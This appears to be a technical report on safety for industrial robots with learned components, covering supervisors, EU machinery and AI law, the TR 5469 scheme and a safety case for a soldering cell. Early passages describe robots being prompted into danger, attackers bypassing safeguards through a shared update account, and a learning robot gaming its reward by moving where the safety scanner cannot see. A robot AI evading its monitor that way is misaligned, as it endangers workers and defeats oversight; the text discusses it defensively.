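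Some attacks don't require changing any files. Google DeepMind published a set of 1,500 prompts designed to persuade a robot to do something dangerous. UA.News reports that a version of DeepMind's system resisted 98.8 per cent of such attempts. At that rate, about 18 of the 1,500 would succeed, and an attacker can keep trying.

The supervisor has to limit the harm from all of these attacks, so its updates need a separate path, with a different key and a technician physically present. If one cloud account can update both the network and the supervisor, an attacker who controls that account can bypass every safeguard in the software.

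### Learning while the robot works

A robot could also change its own network's weights during a shift. The best argument for this is that factory conditions change. Gripper pads wear down, suppliers alter a surface finish, and a network that engineers tested in January may suit the factory less well by June. Kube and colleagues include robust adaptation during operation among the abilities that robots still need to become truly general. A robot that corrects its grip after three dropped parts might also cause fewer interruptions, giving people fewer reasons to enter the cell.

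A network that keeps changing on the robot has no finished version to test. After each change, the robot runs a network that has not passed a regression test, and 100 robots could soon have 100 different networks. An investigator would need the weights from the moment of an accident, so the robot would have to store every change. European machinery law also has special rules for safety components with such "self-evolving behaviour".

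A supervisor addresses some of these objections, because its limits apply whatever weights the robot runs. But it can also affect what the robot learns in unwelcome ways. If the software loses reward whenever a scanner stops the arm, it may learn to move through places the scanner doesn't cover. The arm would then stop less often, and the production manager would probably mistake this for an improvement. Engineers should keep these stops out of the reward, or at least check where the arm goes when the number of stops drops.

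For most factories, collecting data during the shift and releasing a tested update every few weeks gives most of the benefit with far less uncertainty. Small adjustments are a reasonable exception. If the robot can adapt only by shifting its grip up to 3 millimetres in any direction, engineers can test the extremes in advance and let it adapt within that range.

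## Standards, certification and law

An integrator that has built and tested a supervisor still has to meet legal requirements before the robot goes into service. Standards describe how to meet many of these requirements, but most standards were written for conventional hardware and software. Both the standards and the law are much stricter about a neural network when people's safety depends on its output.

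### Standards, certificates and permission to sell

A robot conforms to a standard if it meets every requirement that applies to it. The manufacturer can check this itself and state it in the robot's documents. Certification means that an independent organisation has checked the claim, usually for one model and one edition of the standard. Some robots can legally be sold without a certificate, and having one does not by itself give permission to sell. For example, the certificate that Mantis Robotics announced for its arm does not entitle an integrator to sell a finished cell in the European Union.

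A CE marking is usually the manufacturer's own statement that a machine meets EU law. Under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, authorities presume that a product meets the law if it conforms to a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. This presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. ISO 10218:2025 therefore gives an integrator strong support for the design of a protective stop, but probably little for a neural network that detects people. Manufacturers may also show that a product is safe without following a harmonised standard, though this usually takes more work.

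### Who is answerable

EU machinery law places most duties on manufacturers, and a single robot cell can involve several:

| Company | Usual legal position | What it has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of a scanner or safety software sold separately | Manufacturer of a safety component | Technical documentation, a declaration of conformity and the CE marking |
| Robot maker | Manufacturer of partly completed machinery, because an arm alone has no specific application | Technical documentation, a declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions |
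| Integrator | Manufacturer of the finished cell | A risk assessment, technical documentation, a declaration of conformity and the CE marking |
| Employer | User of the cell | Suitable, well-maintained equipment and trained workers, under workplace safety law |

The integrator has the most responsibility because its declaration covers the whole cell, including parts other companies made. If a network's supplier gave the integrator a wrong error rate, the integrator may be able to claim damages but still has to answer to the authorities for the cell. An employer that builds a cell for its own use is also legally the manufacturer.

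The developer of a grasp planner may have no duties under the Machinery Regulation, since its software is neither a machine nor a safety component. The developer can still be liable after an accident. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts uses of AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469 for short, is an international guide to AI in and around safety functions. It is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements, so a certificate of conformity with it would mean little. According to the report, established safety standards do not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The report covers three uses:

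- AI inside a safety function, such as a network that detects people and stops the robot
- conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, such as a protective stop over a learned planner
- AI as a tool for designing safety functions

India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Its classification scheme, which the report offers as an example, has two parts. The usage level describes what the AI does:

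| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make automatic decisions |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but cannot make automatic decisions |
| B1 | Helps only during development, for a function that can make automatic decisions |
| B2 | Helps only during development, with no automatic decisions possible |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly |
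| D | Is not part of a safety function and cannot affect one, because engineers have separated it and limited its behaviour |

The technology class describes how well engineers can assure the AI. In Class I, existing safety standards are enough. In Class II, they are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce risk as much as necessary. In Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

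A single component can contain elements from different classes. The software library that runs a neural network may be Class I, because developers can review its code in the usual way, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. A small network is more likely to qualify as Class II than a vision-language-action model with billions of parameters if a verification tool can check the small network over its whole range of inputs.

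Level and class together determine what the developer has to do. For Class I, existing standards apply at every level. For Class II at levels A1 to C, the developer needs additional requirements suited to the application. For Class III at these levels, the report offers no accepted solution. At level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function, so existing standards are enough for all three classes. The AI may keep learning during operation only at this level. A robot that adjusts its own network during a shift therefore fits the scheme only if that network cannot affect safety.

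For Class II, the report divides the work into acquiring data, training the model and producing outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they need, the methods for achieving them and the criteria for accepting the result. The following example shows how this could work for a network that detects people:

| Stage | Desired property | Possible acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring data | The images include all postures that occur in the cell | Every posture in the risk assessment appears under every lighting condition |
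| Training | Detection does not depend on reflective vests | The network misses people without vests no more often than people with them |
| Producing outputs | A late result cannot delay the stop | The robot stops if no result arrives within 100 milliseconds |

The developer then has to combine these criteria into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The report does not give a universal miss rate or number of images, so two assessors could follow it carefully and reach different verdicts on the same detector.

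### Four components in the scheme

| Component | Likely level | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp planner under a certified stop | D | C if the planner affects how often the stop has to act |
| Learned detector that triggers the stop | A1 | C if it only adds protection that the safety claim does not need |
| Network that diagnoses faults in the safety system | A2 | A1 if it can decide by itself whether the robot may run |
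| Network used only in design | B1 or B2 | A1 or A2 if the network also runs in the finished safety system |

The grasp planner's level depends on whether the cell is fenced. In a fenced cell, the stop acts when someone opens the gate, and the planner doesn't affect how often that happens, so level D is reasonable. In an open cell, a planner that often swings the arm towards a walkway makes the stop act more often. The report gives such a change in demand on a safety system as an example of level C.

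The difference between levels C and D could decide whether an integrator may use a large model. A Class III planner is acceptable at level D but has no accepted solution at level C. To argue for level D, the integrator would have to show that the stop gives enough protection for every motion the planner can command, however often the stop has to act, which a certificate for the stop's electronics does not show.

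The person detector is at level A1 because its output directly determines whether the robot stops. If its developers cannot gather enough evidence to place it in Class II, the scheme offers no way to use it for this purpose. The same detector can be at level C if a certified scanner already provides all the protection the safety claim depends on and the detector only slows the robot further.

A fault-diagnosis network that warns a technician about worn brakes fits level A2. The report cautions that this classification depends on how much safety relies on the diagnosis. If technicians inspect the brakes only after a warning, the network's failure to give one could be as serious as a fault in the stop itself.

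B1 and B2 are harder to tell apart for design tools, because almost every protective stop acts automatically once in service. A sensible interpretation is that B1 applies to a network that generates the stop's decision rules, and B2 to one that only suggests test cases for an engineer to review.

ISO and IEC are preparing ISO/IEC TS 22440 as a successor to TR 5469, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements, so TS 22440 would give assessors a firmer basis. Until final publication, a supplier that claims conformity should state which draft it used, and a buyer should not treat the claim as equivalent to certification under an established standard.

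### Third-party assessment in the European Union

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) gives the date as 14 January, but the EU corrected this within days of publishing the law, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

Most machinery needs no outside assessment before sale. The exceptions are in Annex I, which has two parts. For some of them, a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products, has to examine the product:

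| Product | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Listed in Part A | A notified body |
| Listed in Part B, and built to harmonised standards that cover all relevant requirements | The manufacturer |
| Listed in Part B, but not built to such standards | A notified body |
| Not listed | The manufacturer |

Part A has six entries, two of which concern machine learning. One covers safety components whose "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" ensures a safety function. The other covers machinery with embedded systems of this kind, but "in respect only of those systems". If an integrator builds a self-evolving detector that ensures a safety function into a robot cell, the notified body therefore has to assess the detector but not the conveyor or the gripper.

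The manufacturer can choose one of three procedures. In a type-examination, the notified body examines the design, and the manufacturer then ensures that each unit matches it. Under full quality assurance, the notified body assesses and monitors the manufacturer's system for designing, building and testing its products. Unit verification covers a single machine, which suits a one-off robot cell.

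Even conventional safety equipment can require outside assessment. Part B covers logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people, including separately sold safety controllers and laser scanners. Manufacturers can assess these products themselves only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements, including new ones on protection against hacking. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), products with digital elements may need assessment by a notified body if no suitable standard is available. The standard on protection against hacking, EN 50742, was due for publication in October 2026.

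According to the minutes, type-examination certificates under the 2006 directive remain valid until they expire, but the product must meet any new requirements that apply to it. Its manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate that covers only cybersecurity, AI safety or both.

### What counts as "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. The term could be read to cover only systems that continue to learn after sale, or any trained model, even one whose weights never change again. Most networks in use are frozen after training, so the broader reading would cover far more products.

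The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" favours the narrow reading, because a frozen network does not evolve by itself. The term would also add little to "using machine learning approaches" if it covered every trained model. The rules on risk assessment also support the narrow reading, since they require manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise during a machine's life as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour.

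Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for the broad reading. It considers a learned system risky because its behaviour comes from data and is hard to predict, whether or not it is still learning. The narrow reading would leave most learned safety functions out of Part A, although they pose much the same problem for an assessor as those that still learn. The regulation's reasons for putting a dangerous product in Part A include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty in the methods for assessing new technologies, and both can apply to a frozen network.

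This is a good argument for assessing such networks, but a weaker one about what the law currently means. Intertek cites expert interpretations without naming the experts, and it sells AI assessments, so it would benefit from the broad reading. It also treats a network's ability to respond to unfamiliar patterns as a form of evolved behaviour. By that standard, a thermostat would be self-evolving, because it can respond to a temperature it has never measured before.

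The dispute matters less for some products than for others:

| Learned component | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen person detector, sold separately | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover it fully | Notified body |
| Frozen person detector that an integrator develops for its own cell | The integrator | Notified body, for the detector only |
| Person detector that keeps learning in use | Notified body | Notified body |
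| Grasp planner outside all safety functions | The integrator | The integrator |

For now, a separately sold detector probably needs assessment by a notified body on either reading. Even if it is not in Part A, it belongs in Part B as a device that detects people, and harmonised standards are unlikely to cover all the risks of a learned detector. The readings differ most for detectors that integrators develop for their own cells, which could avoid outside assessment on the narrow reading even though they do the same job.

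Official guidance on AI safety functions is not yet settled. In March 2025, the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest* invited experts to help write a guide to the Machinery Regulation. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, covering cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The editorial group had not yet fully agreed on the draft about AI safety functions.

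The Commission confirmed to its expert group that even a finished guide will not be binding. If a dispute reaches court, judges will decide what the regulation means. A manufacturer that relies on the narrow reading should therefore record its reasons and find out early whether a notified body could assess the product if necessary.

### Software updates as substantial modifications

A change to a machine already on the market can turn the company that makes it into a manufacturer, with all the duties that follow. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

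- The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The change makes it necessary to add guards or protective devices that require a modification of the safety control system, or to take extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Suppose an integrator plans monthly updates to a grasp planner, and its original risk assessment covers every motion the supervisor will allow. An update within those limits is not a substantial modification, because the manufacturer planned it and it creates no new hazard. If the employer instead installs another company's planner, raises the arm's speed limit and has to add a scanner to the safety controller, the change probably meets all three conditions. If so, the employer becomes the manufacturer of the modified cell, or only of the affected machine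 if the risk assessment shows that the rest is unaffected.

The definition does not cover every dangerous update. Suppose an employer retrains a person detector on its own images, and the detector begins to miss people in dark clothes. The manufacturer did not plan the retraining, and the risk has increased. But if restoring the old network solves the problem, the change may not require a new protective device, and so may not count as substantial. The employer would still have to stop using the unsafe detector under workplace safety law.

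Planned updates can also need outside approval. After a type-examination, manufacturers normally have to inform the notified body of changes that could affect the product's conformity and get its approval. A company that retrains a certified person detector every month could therefore need up to 12 approvals a year, though it could retrain a grasp planner that is not part of the safety functions just as often without approval.

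### Records for the authorities

Manufacturers must keep technical documentation for at least 10 years after a machine goes on the market or into service. Authorities can make a reasoned request for the source code or programming logic if they need it to check conformity. The regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that is unambiguous and understandable to humans. A supervisor's rules fit this definition well, unlike a neural network's weights. An inspector who received only the code that runs a network would learn very little about when the network fails to detect someone.

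Annex III of the regulation, which contains the safety requirements, also covers records during operation. The control system must be able to log safety software versions and interventions for five years after an upload. For autonomous machinery with self-evolving behaviour, it must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for one year. Authorities can request these records to check conformity. One year may be too short to investigate a rare fault, so a factory may want to keep the data around each intervention for longer.

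The same annex requires that such machinery stay within its defined task and movement space. A supervisor with fixed limits is an obvious way to ensure this. Where relevant, the machine must also give operators an understandable account of what it is going to do and why. A simple display such as "moving to tray 2 because tray 1 is full" could do this if the reason comes from the program that chose the tray, not from a language model that explains the choice afterwards.

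### What changed in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would originally have applied its requirements for high-risk systems directly to machinery. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, so only a few of the Act's provisions, including those on classification and real-world testing, now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery.

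The European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules, such as those on risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that machine manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

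| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Machinery moves to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to the uses in its Annex III, such as evaluating workers |
| 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements in machinery law have to apply by this date |

The Machinery Regulation may apply for up to 18 months without the additional AI requirements. During this time, the existing safety requirements and the rules on notified bodies still apply to learned safety functions. Until harmonised standards for AI in machinery are available, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they meet the AI requirements.

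The move does not exempt everything in a robot cell. If an employer uses the safety camera to rate how fast people work, that use can be high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act, whatever machinery law requires of the camera.

The July regulation also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only improves performance or convenience does not. The definition still includes components whose failure endangers people, so a grasp planner that could throw a part over the fence might count as a safety component, although its developer intended it only to pick parts faster. An integrator can weaken the case for classifying it this way by showing that the fence and the supervisor contain every part the robot might throw.

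### The United States and China

The United States has no general equivalent of the CE marking for robots. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, from the trade association A3, adopts both parts of ISO 10218:2025 as a national standard. A3 also planned a third part for companies that use robots. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or local rule makes it binding.

OSHA regulates employers and does not approve robots for sale. It has no regulation specifically for robots, so it relies on general rules about machine guarding and shutting off power during maintenance. Employers also have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. Although R15.06 is voluntary, OSHA can use it to help show that a hazard was recognised and that a practical remedy existed.

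An American employer could replace a scanner with a learned person detector without a federal assessment beforehand. This makes new technology easier to introduce, but the employer may find out only after an inspection or an accident that OSHA considers the detector inadequate. Many buyers ask for private certification to reduce this uncertainty.

In China, the prefix GB marks a mandatory national standard and GB/T a voluntary one. The robot safety standards GB 11291.1 and GB 11291.2 are based on earlier editions of ISO 10218. A manufacturer that has built a robot to the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 still has to compare that edition with the Chinese standards in force, because the requirements may differ.

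### Humanoids

Standards for conventional industrial arms do not fully cover a robot that falls when it loses power. ISO is preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. It plans to publish the standard in 2028, and nobody can certify a humanoid to it before then.

Manufacturers can legally sell humanoids in the EU even though no dedicated standard exists, but they have to show that the robots meet the legal safety requirements, including for falls. A humanoid without learned safety functions is not listed in Annex I, so its manufacturer can assess it without a notified body. If a neural network keeps the robot upright and a fall could injure someone, the manufacturer also has to consider whether balancing is a safety function. If it is, whether a notified body has to assess the network depends on the disputed meaning of "self-evolving".

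### Do the rules favour conventional supervisors?

The rules give manufacturers a strong incentive to keep learned components out of safety functions. With a conventional scanner and a fixed-rule supervisor, an integrator can usually assess its own cell and update the planner freely within the planned limits. If a learned detector provides the protective stop, the integrator may need a notified body, further approvals after retraining and evidence that no harmonised standard covers. TR 5469 reinforces this incentive, since it accepts any class of AI at level D but requires much more at level A1.

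Supporters of this approach can argue that it puts the burden of proof on learned components, where the evidence is weakest. There is no generally accepted way to show that a learned detector meets PL d, while engineers have decades of experience with scanners. Manufacturers can still use learning for the robot's main task, where it brings most of its commercial benefit.

Critics can reply that conventional scanners have weaknesses too, such as failing to detect hands and triggering needless stops that draw workers into the cell. If a learned detector could reduce either problem, a rule that discouraged its use could make the factory less safe.

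A similar disagreement has arisen over ordinary fences. According to European Commission minutes, France objected that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for risk assessment, would allow alternatives to physical guards where these are impractical, which France considers incompatible with the Machinery Regulation. Other participants argued that guards should not be the only acceptable solution. The group agreed that the draft needed improvement and better alignment with the regulation.

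The incentive is easier to defend for the protective stop than for an additional detector that can only slow the robot further, because a missed detection in the protective stop can leave a worker with no other protection. TR 5469 would place the additional detector at level C, but EU law may treat it as a safety function if its manufacturer presents it as a way to reduce risk. A manufacturer could avoid the stricter assessment by selling the same detector as a productivity feature or by leaving it out, neither of which would make workers safer.

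The Commission can move learned safety components from Part A to Part B without a new law from Parliament and the Council. Manufacturers could then assess their own products if they followed suitable harmonised standards. The move would be hard to justify until those standards exist and assessors can reliably measure how often, and for how long, a detector misses people.

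## A safety case for one factory cell

Certificates, test results and hardware ratings each cover only part of a robot cell. Engineers combine them in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the whole system is acceptably safe in a stated operating domain. In 2026, engineers at the Korean robot company Neuromeka published an account of a cell in which robots with learned components solder electric motors. The account contains enough numbers to draft a safety case for the cell and see where the case fails.

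### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A safety case begins with a claim, for example that the arm will stop before it touches anyone. The argument breaks this into smaller claims: the scanner detects everyone who comes near, its signal reaches the brakes within 0.1 seconds, and the brakes stop the arm within another 0.3 seconds. Each needs evidence, such as a record of measured stopping times. The argument also depends on assumptions, perhaps that nobody runs towards the robot. If someone does run, the conclusion may be false even though every measurement is correct. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, assumptions and evidence, so a reader can quickly spot an unsupported claim.

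Researchers at the University of York have written two widely cited guides to safety cases for systems that learn or act autonomously. One of them, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), covers the learned component. It divides the work into six stages: defining what the component must do for the system to be safe, turning this into measurable requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. It is mainly for networks that engineers train on labelled examples before use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a network that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake, and notes that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

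*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole system. The developer starts with where and how the system will operate, identifies the hazardous situations that could arise there, and defines how the system must behave to avoid them. Later stages cover requirements, design, failures and verification. SACE also requires a separate argument that the system stays safe if it leaves its operating domain. At certain points, the developer has to justify confidence in the argument itself, for instance by showing that the list of hazards is complete enough.

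The two guides fit together because AMLAS takes its requirements from the safety analysis of the whole system. If a conventional component provides backup, the requirement on the learned component may be less demanding. But engineers can't simply copy a safety argument from one cell to another. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) warns that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous, because it holds only in the context it was written for.

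### The soldering cell

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes two six-joint arms that work at one table without a fence. One arm uses a gripper to pick up a motor, put it in a holder and push three cables into holes in its circuit board, with a clearance of 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres. The other arm uses a soldering iron to solder the cables in place. A worker brings parts and removes finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes.

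The company used learning only where conventional programming had struggled:

| Job | Method | Real training data |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding the order of steps | A state machine, with movements taught in advance | None |
| Grasping the motor | Learned visual servoing | 8 minutes |
| Inserting a cable | Imitation learning | 20 minutes |
| Bringing the iron to the joint | Imitation learning | 4 minutes |
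| Detecting people and obstacles | A neural network that reads 3D laser scans | 7 minutes, plus simulated scans |

Another network, which locates the holes in the circuit board, needed nine minutes of data. A force sensor under the motor provides a simple check on the insertion network. If a cable jams and the force gets too high, the arm pulls back a few millimetres and tries again.

In 5 hours and 10 minutes on a working production line, the cell made 108 motors and succeeded in 322 of 324 cable operations (99.4 per cent). Both failures involved a black cable, and each motor has only one, so two of the 108 motors were defective. The running time excludes three stoppages, one for a solder jam and two because the worker had forgotten to load cables.

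The robot cell's cycle took 159 seconds on average, compared with 141 for experienced workers. With slowdowns and pauses for people, the cell needed about 172 seconds per motor. The factory still gains, because the worker can do other jobs in the meantime. Kim and colleagues estimate that this stage of production could make 81 to 99 per cent more motors in the same time, but that the factory's total output would rise by only about 5 per cent.

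The team also compared its controllers with other methods, using 150 trials per task. Its controllers succeeded in more than 99 per cent of trials, failing at most once per task. The team fine-tuned π0.5, a large vision-language-action model, on the same small amount of data. The model reached the motors reliably but often gripped them at the wrong angle, and it inserted cables less successfully than conventional camera software. The conventional software failed when reflections or cables hid the holes, or when the depth camera's readings were too noisy.

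This comparison probably understates what the other methods could do. The large model might improve with more demonstrations, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that better 3D cameras would help the conventional software, though at a higher price. They all work for Neuromeka. Small networks with separate jobs were good enough, and that result is more useful for a safety case than the comparison, because engineers can test each network against its own criterion for success.

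### Why two cables came loose

In both failures, the tip of the cable caught on the edge of its hole, and the arm kept pushing until the cable bent and snapped in. The jolt made the cable and the gripper vibrate, and for a moment the cable was fully inserted. The insertion network, which also estimates the probability that it has succeeded, reported success, and the state machine ended the insertion. The cable then settled partly out of the hole and came loose during later handling. A worker noticed both defects during routine inspection and repaired each in about 47 seconds.

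The state machine followed its rule correctly, but the learned signal had come too early. The rule was also too lax, because it accepted a success signal that lasted only an instant. Neuromeka has since changed the rule so that the signal must persist for half a second, which required no retraining. This is a good argument for keeping the sequence of steps in a readable program, where engineers could trace and correct the fault. The new rule would not help if a reflection made a half-inserted cable look fully inserted for as long as the lighting stayed the same.

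### The four premises in this cell

Most of the designs described so far use a readable supervisor to watch over a black box, but in this cell the supervisor that protects people is also a black box. A laser scanner in one corner measures the surroundings in 3D, and a network estimates ten times a second which parts of the space are occupied. If it finds an obstacle in the stop zone, which covers the working area, both arms stop. If it finds one only in the slow-down zone, which extends 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table, the arms slow to 70 per cent of normal speed. Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype and do not claim it is a certified safety system. They or an integrator would have to close the gaps below before relying on it.

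The first of the four premises for a supervised robot is that every command passes through the supervisor. This is reasonable for the arms' movements, because a conventional controller enforces the speed limits on every joint. But the monitor has no control over the temperature of the soldering iron, which can burn someone after the arms have stopped. The hot iron also weakens the premise that the backup controller can always reach a safe state. If the arms stop while the iron is touching a circuit board, somebody or something still has to move the iron away.

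Whether the monitor recognises people in time is the hardest premise to support. The stages of AMLAS show where the evidence runs out:

| Stage | Question about the monitor | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What must it do? | Stop or slow the arms when something enters a zone |
| Requirements | How small an object must it detect, and how reliably? | A threshold for the occupied share of a zone, but no permitted miss rate |
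| Data | Do the data represent the people in the cell? | Simulated boxes, and real scans without people |
| Training | Why this network and these settings? | The design, the settings and the reasons for adding real scans |
| Verification | How often does it miss people in new data? | No miss rate |
| Deployment | Does it work in the factory? | The arms repeatedly slowed or stopped for workers |

The training data are the weakest part of the safety case. The simulated scans used moving boxes in place of people. The real scans all showed an empty cell, and the team labelled them as empty because a network trained only in simulation had kept detecting obstacles that weren't there. These real scans made up half of the training data, which could teach a network that a realistic scan means nobody is there. The monitor responded to workers many times, so it clearly did not learn this completely,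 but only a test with real people in many postures would show how often it fails.

The threshold also sets a minimum size for objects that can stop the arms. The network divides space into cubes with 5-centimetre sides, and the fixed stop zone in the published settings contains 8,910 of them. The arms stop only when more than 0.1 per cent of these cubes, or at least nine, are occupied. A flat hand may fill only eight, so it could enter up to the wrist before the arms stop. In their distance calculation, Kim and colleagues allow 0.21 metres for such intrusions, about the length of a hand.

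The last premise, that the supervisor is dependable and independent, also lacks support. The monitor relies on one scanner and one network, and nobody has assigned the monitor a performance level.

### Do the zones leave enough room?

To calculate the separation distance, Kim and colleagues assume that a person moves at 2 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm stops 0.01 seconds later. With their other allowances, the standard formula gives 0.49 metres plus 0.1 seconds times the arm's speed, or 0.59 metres when the arm moves at 1 m/s.

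The fixed zones do not guarantee that the arms stop before contact. The slow-down zone is 0.3 to 0.6 metres wide, and the arms begin to stop only when a person has crossed it and reached the stop zone. An arm may then be working right at the edge of the stop zone. A hand moving at 2 m/s crosses the narrowest part of the slow-down zone in 0.15 seconds, during which the monitor processes one or two scans.

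The assumed stopping time is also hard to believe. Kim and colleagues allow 5 millimetres of braking distance, which for even braking in 0.01 seconds implies an initial speed of 1 m/s and a deceleration of 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity. The reaction time is optimistic too. The monitor runs once every 0.1 seconds, so a person who enters just after a scan may wait that long for the next one, before the network has computed anything. More cautious values nearly double the distance:

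| Assumptions for an arm moving at 1 m/s | Separation distance |
|---|---|
| Published values | 0.59 m |
| Braking takes 0.1 seconds | 0.81 m |
| Braking takes 0.1 seconds and the reaction 0.2 seconds | 1.11 m |

Kim and colleagues also analysed a stop zone that moves with the arms and grows with their speed. This comes much closer to proper speed and separation monitoring, because the distance is measured from the arms themselves, but it would still need measured stopping times. The team estimates that it would add 11 per cent to production time, compared with 9 per cent for the fixed zones.

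### Is contact harmless at 70 per cent speed?

Since the robot arms may touch someone before they stop, the safety argument also depends on power and force limiting. Kim and colleagues calculated that at 70 per cent speed, the more energetic robot arm carries at most 0.295 joules. Their limits for contact with a person are 0.49 joules for the hand, 1.3 to 1.5 for the arm and 1.6 for the chest. The limit for the face is only 0.11 joules, so contact there could involve up to 2.7 times the permitted energy.

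The safety case treats contact with the face as unlikely because the arms work below 1.2 metres, lower than a standing adult's head. But people bend down to look for a dropped cable or clear a solder jam, and serious robot accidents often happen during such interruptions. Slowing the arms to about 43 per cent of their current speed would bring the impact energy below the limit for the face too.

The calculation covers only blunt contact with someone who is free to move away. It does not cover a hand trapped between the gripper and the motor holder, or any contact with the soldering iron. Even a gentle touch from a hot iron causes a burn, so speed limits alone cannot make this contact safe. The cell needs a guard around the tip, or a rule requiring the iron to be put in its stand when someone approaches.

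### One miss can defeat two layers

The cell appears to protect people in two ways, by stopping the arms and by slowing them enough to make contact tolerable. Both depend on the same network, so if it misses a worker, the arms neither stop nor slow down. Energy rises with the square of speed, so the 0.295 joules at 70 per cent of full speed become about 0.60 joules at full speed, above the limit for a hand. The robot also has a built-in collision stop, but it reacts only after contact, and Kim and colleagues cite a deep-learning method for it too.

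A fixed speed limit would separate the two layers. At 90 per cent of normal speed, the more energetic arm would carry 0.49 joules, just within the limit for a hand, even if the monitor missed someone. If the safety controller enforced this speed limit all the time, a cycle would take at most 177 seconds instead of 159. That delay is small compared with the benefit of a layer that works without the network, though the speed limit would not protect a face or a trapped hand.

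The quality checks Neuromeka added later have a similar weakness. To test a soldered joint, the robot opens the clamp and uses the insertion network to check whether the cable is fully in its hole. If it is, the robot classes the cable as loose, on the assumption that it has dropped back in. Any other output counts as a good joint. If the improved insertion check passed a half-inserted cable, this second check would probably pass it too. In stress tests, the soldering check detected 78 per cent of failures.

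Two different sensors can still fail for the same reason. Suppose random faults keep a certified scanner from reacting in one approach in 100,000, and the neural monitor misses one person in 100. If these failures are independent, both happen together in one approach in 10 million. But if a parked trolley hides people from both sensors in one approach in 10,000, the two layers fail together about 1,000 times as often. Mounting the sensors in opposite corners and giving them separate power supplies would make shared failures less likely. An attacker who reaches a network shared by both sensors could also disable them together. SACE assumes that engineers look for such common causes throughout development and include them in the safety requirements.

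### What five hours without an injury can show

No injury was reported during the run, but this is weak evidence of safety. By the same calculation as for test hours, 5 hours and 10 minutes without a dangerous failure supports only a claim of fewer than about 0.6 such failures per hour, at 95 per cent confidence. The upper limit for PL d is one dangerous failure per million hours, so a test would have to run about 580,000 times as long without one to show that the cell meets that limit.

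Counting visits gives a similar result. If a worker came every 12 to 15 minutes, the run included 20 to 26 visits. Even if none of those visits would have led to an injury in the worst case, the true rate of dangerous visits could still be more than one in ten.

### Completing the case

A safety case for the cell would currently look like this:

| Claim | Evidence so far | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
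| The cell stays within its operating domain | Tests with one production process in one factory | Written limits, and a tested response outside them |
| The team has found the hazards | An analysis of blunt contact | Burns, trapping and maintenance |
| The arms stop in time | Two zones and a distance formula | A certified stop and measured stopping times |
| Contact is tolerable | Energy at reduced speed | A speed limit that does not depend on the monitor |
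| The cell stays safe when something breaks | Tests of eight production faults | Faults in the safety equipment itself |
| The cell stays safe over time | One run of about five hours | Field monitoring and rules for updates |

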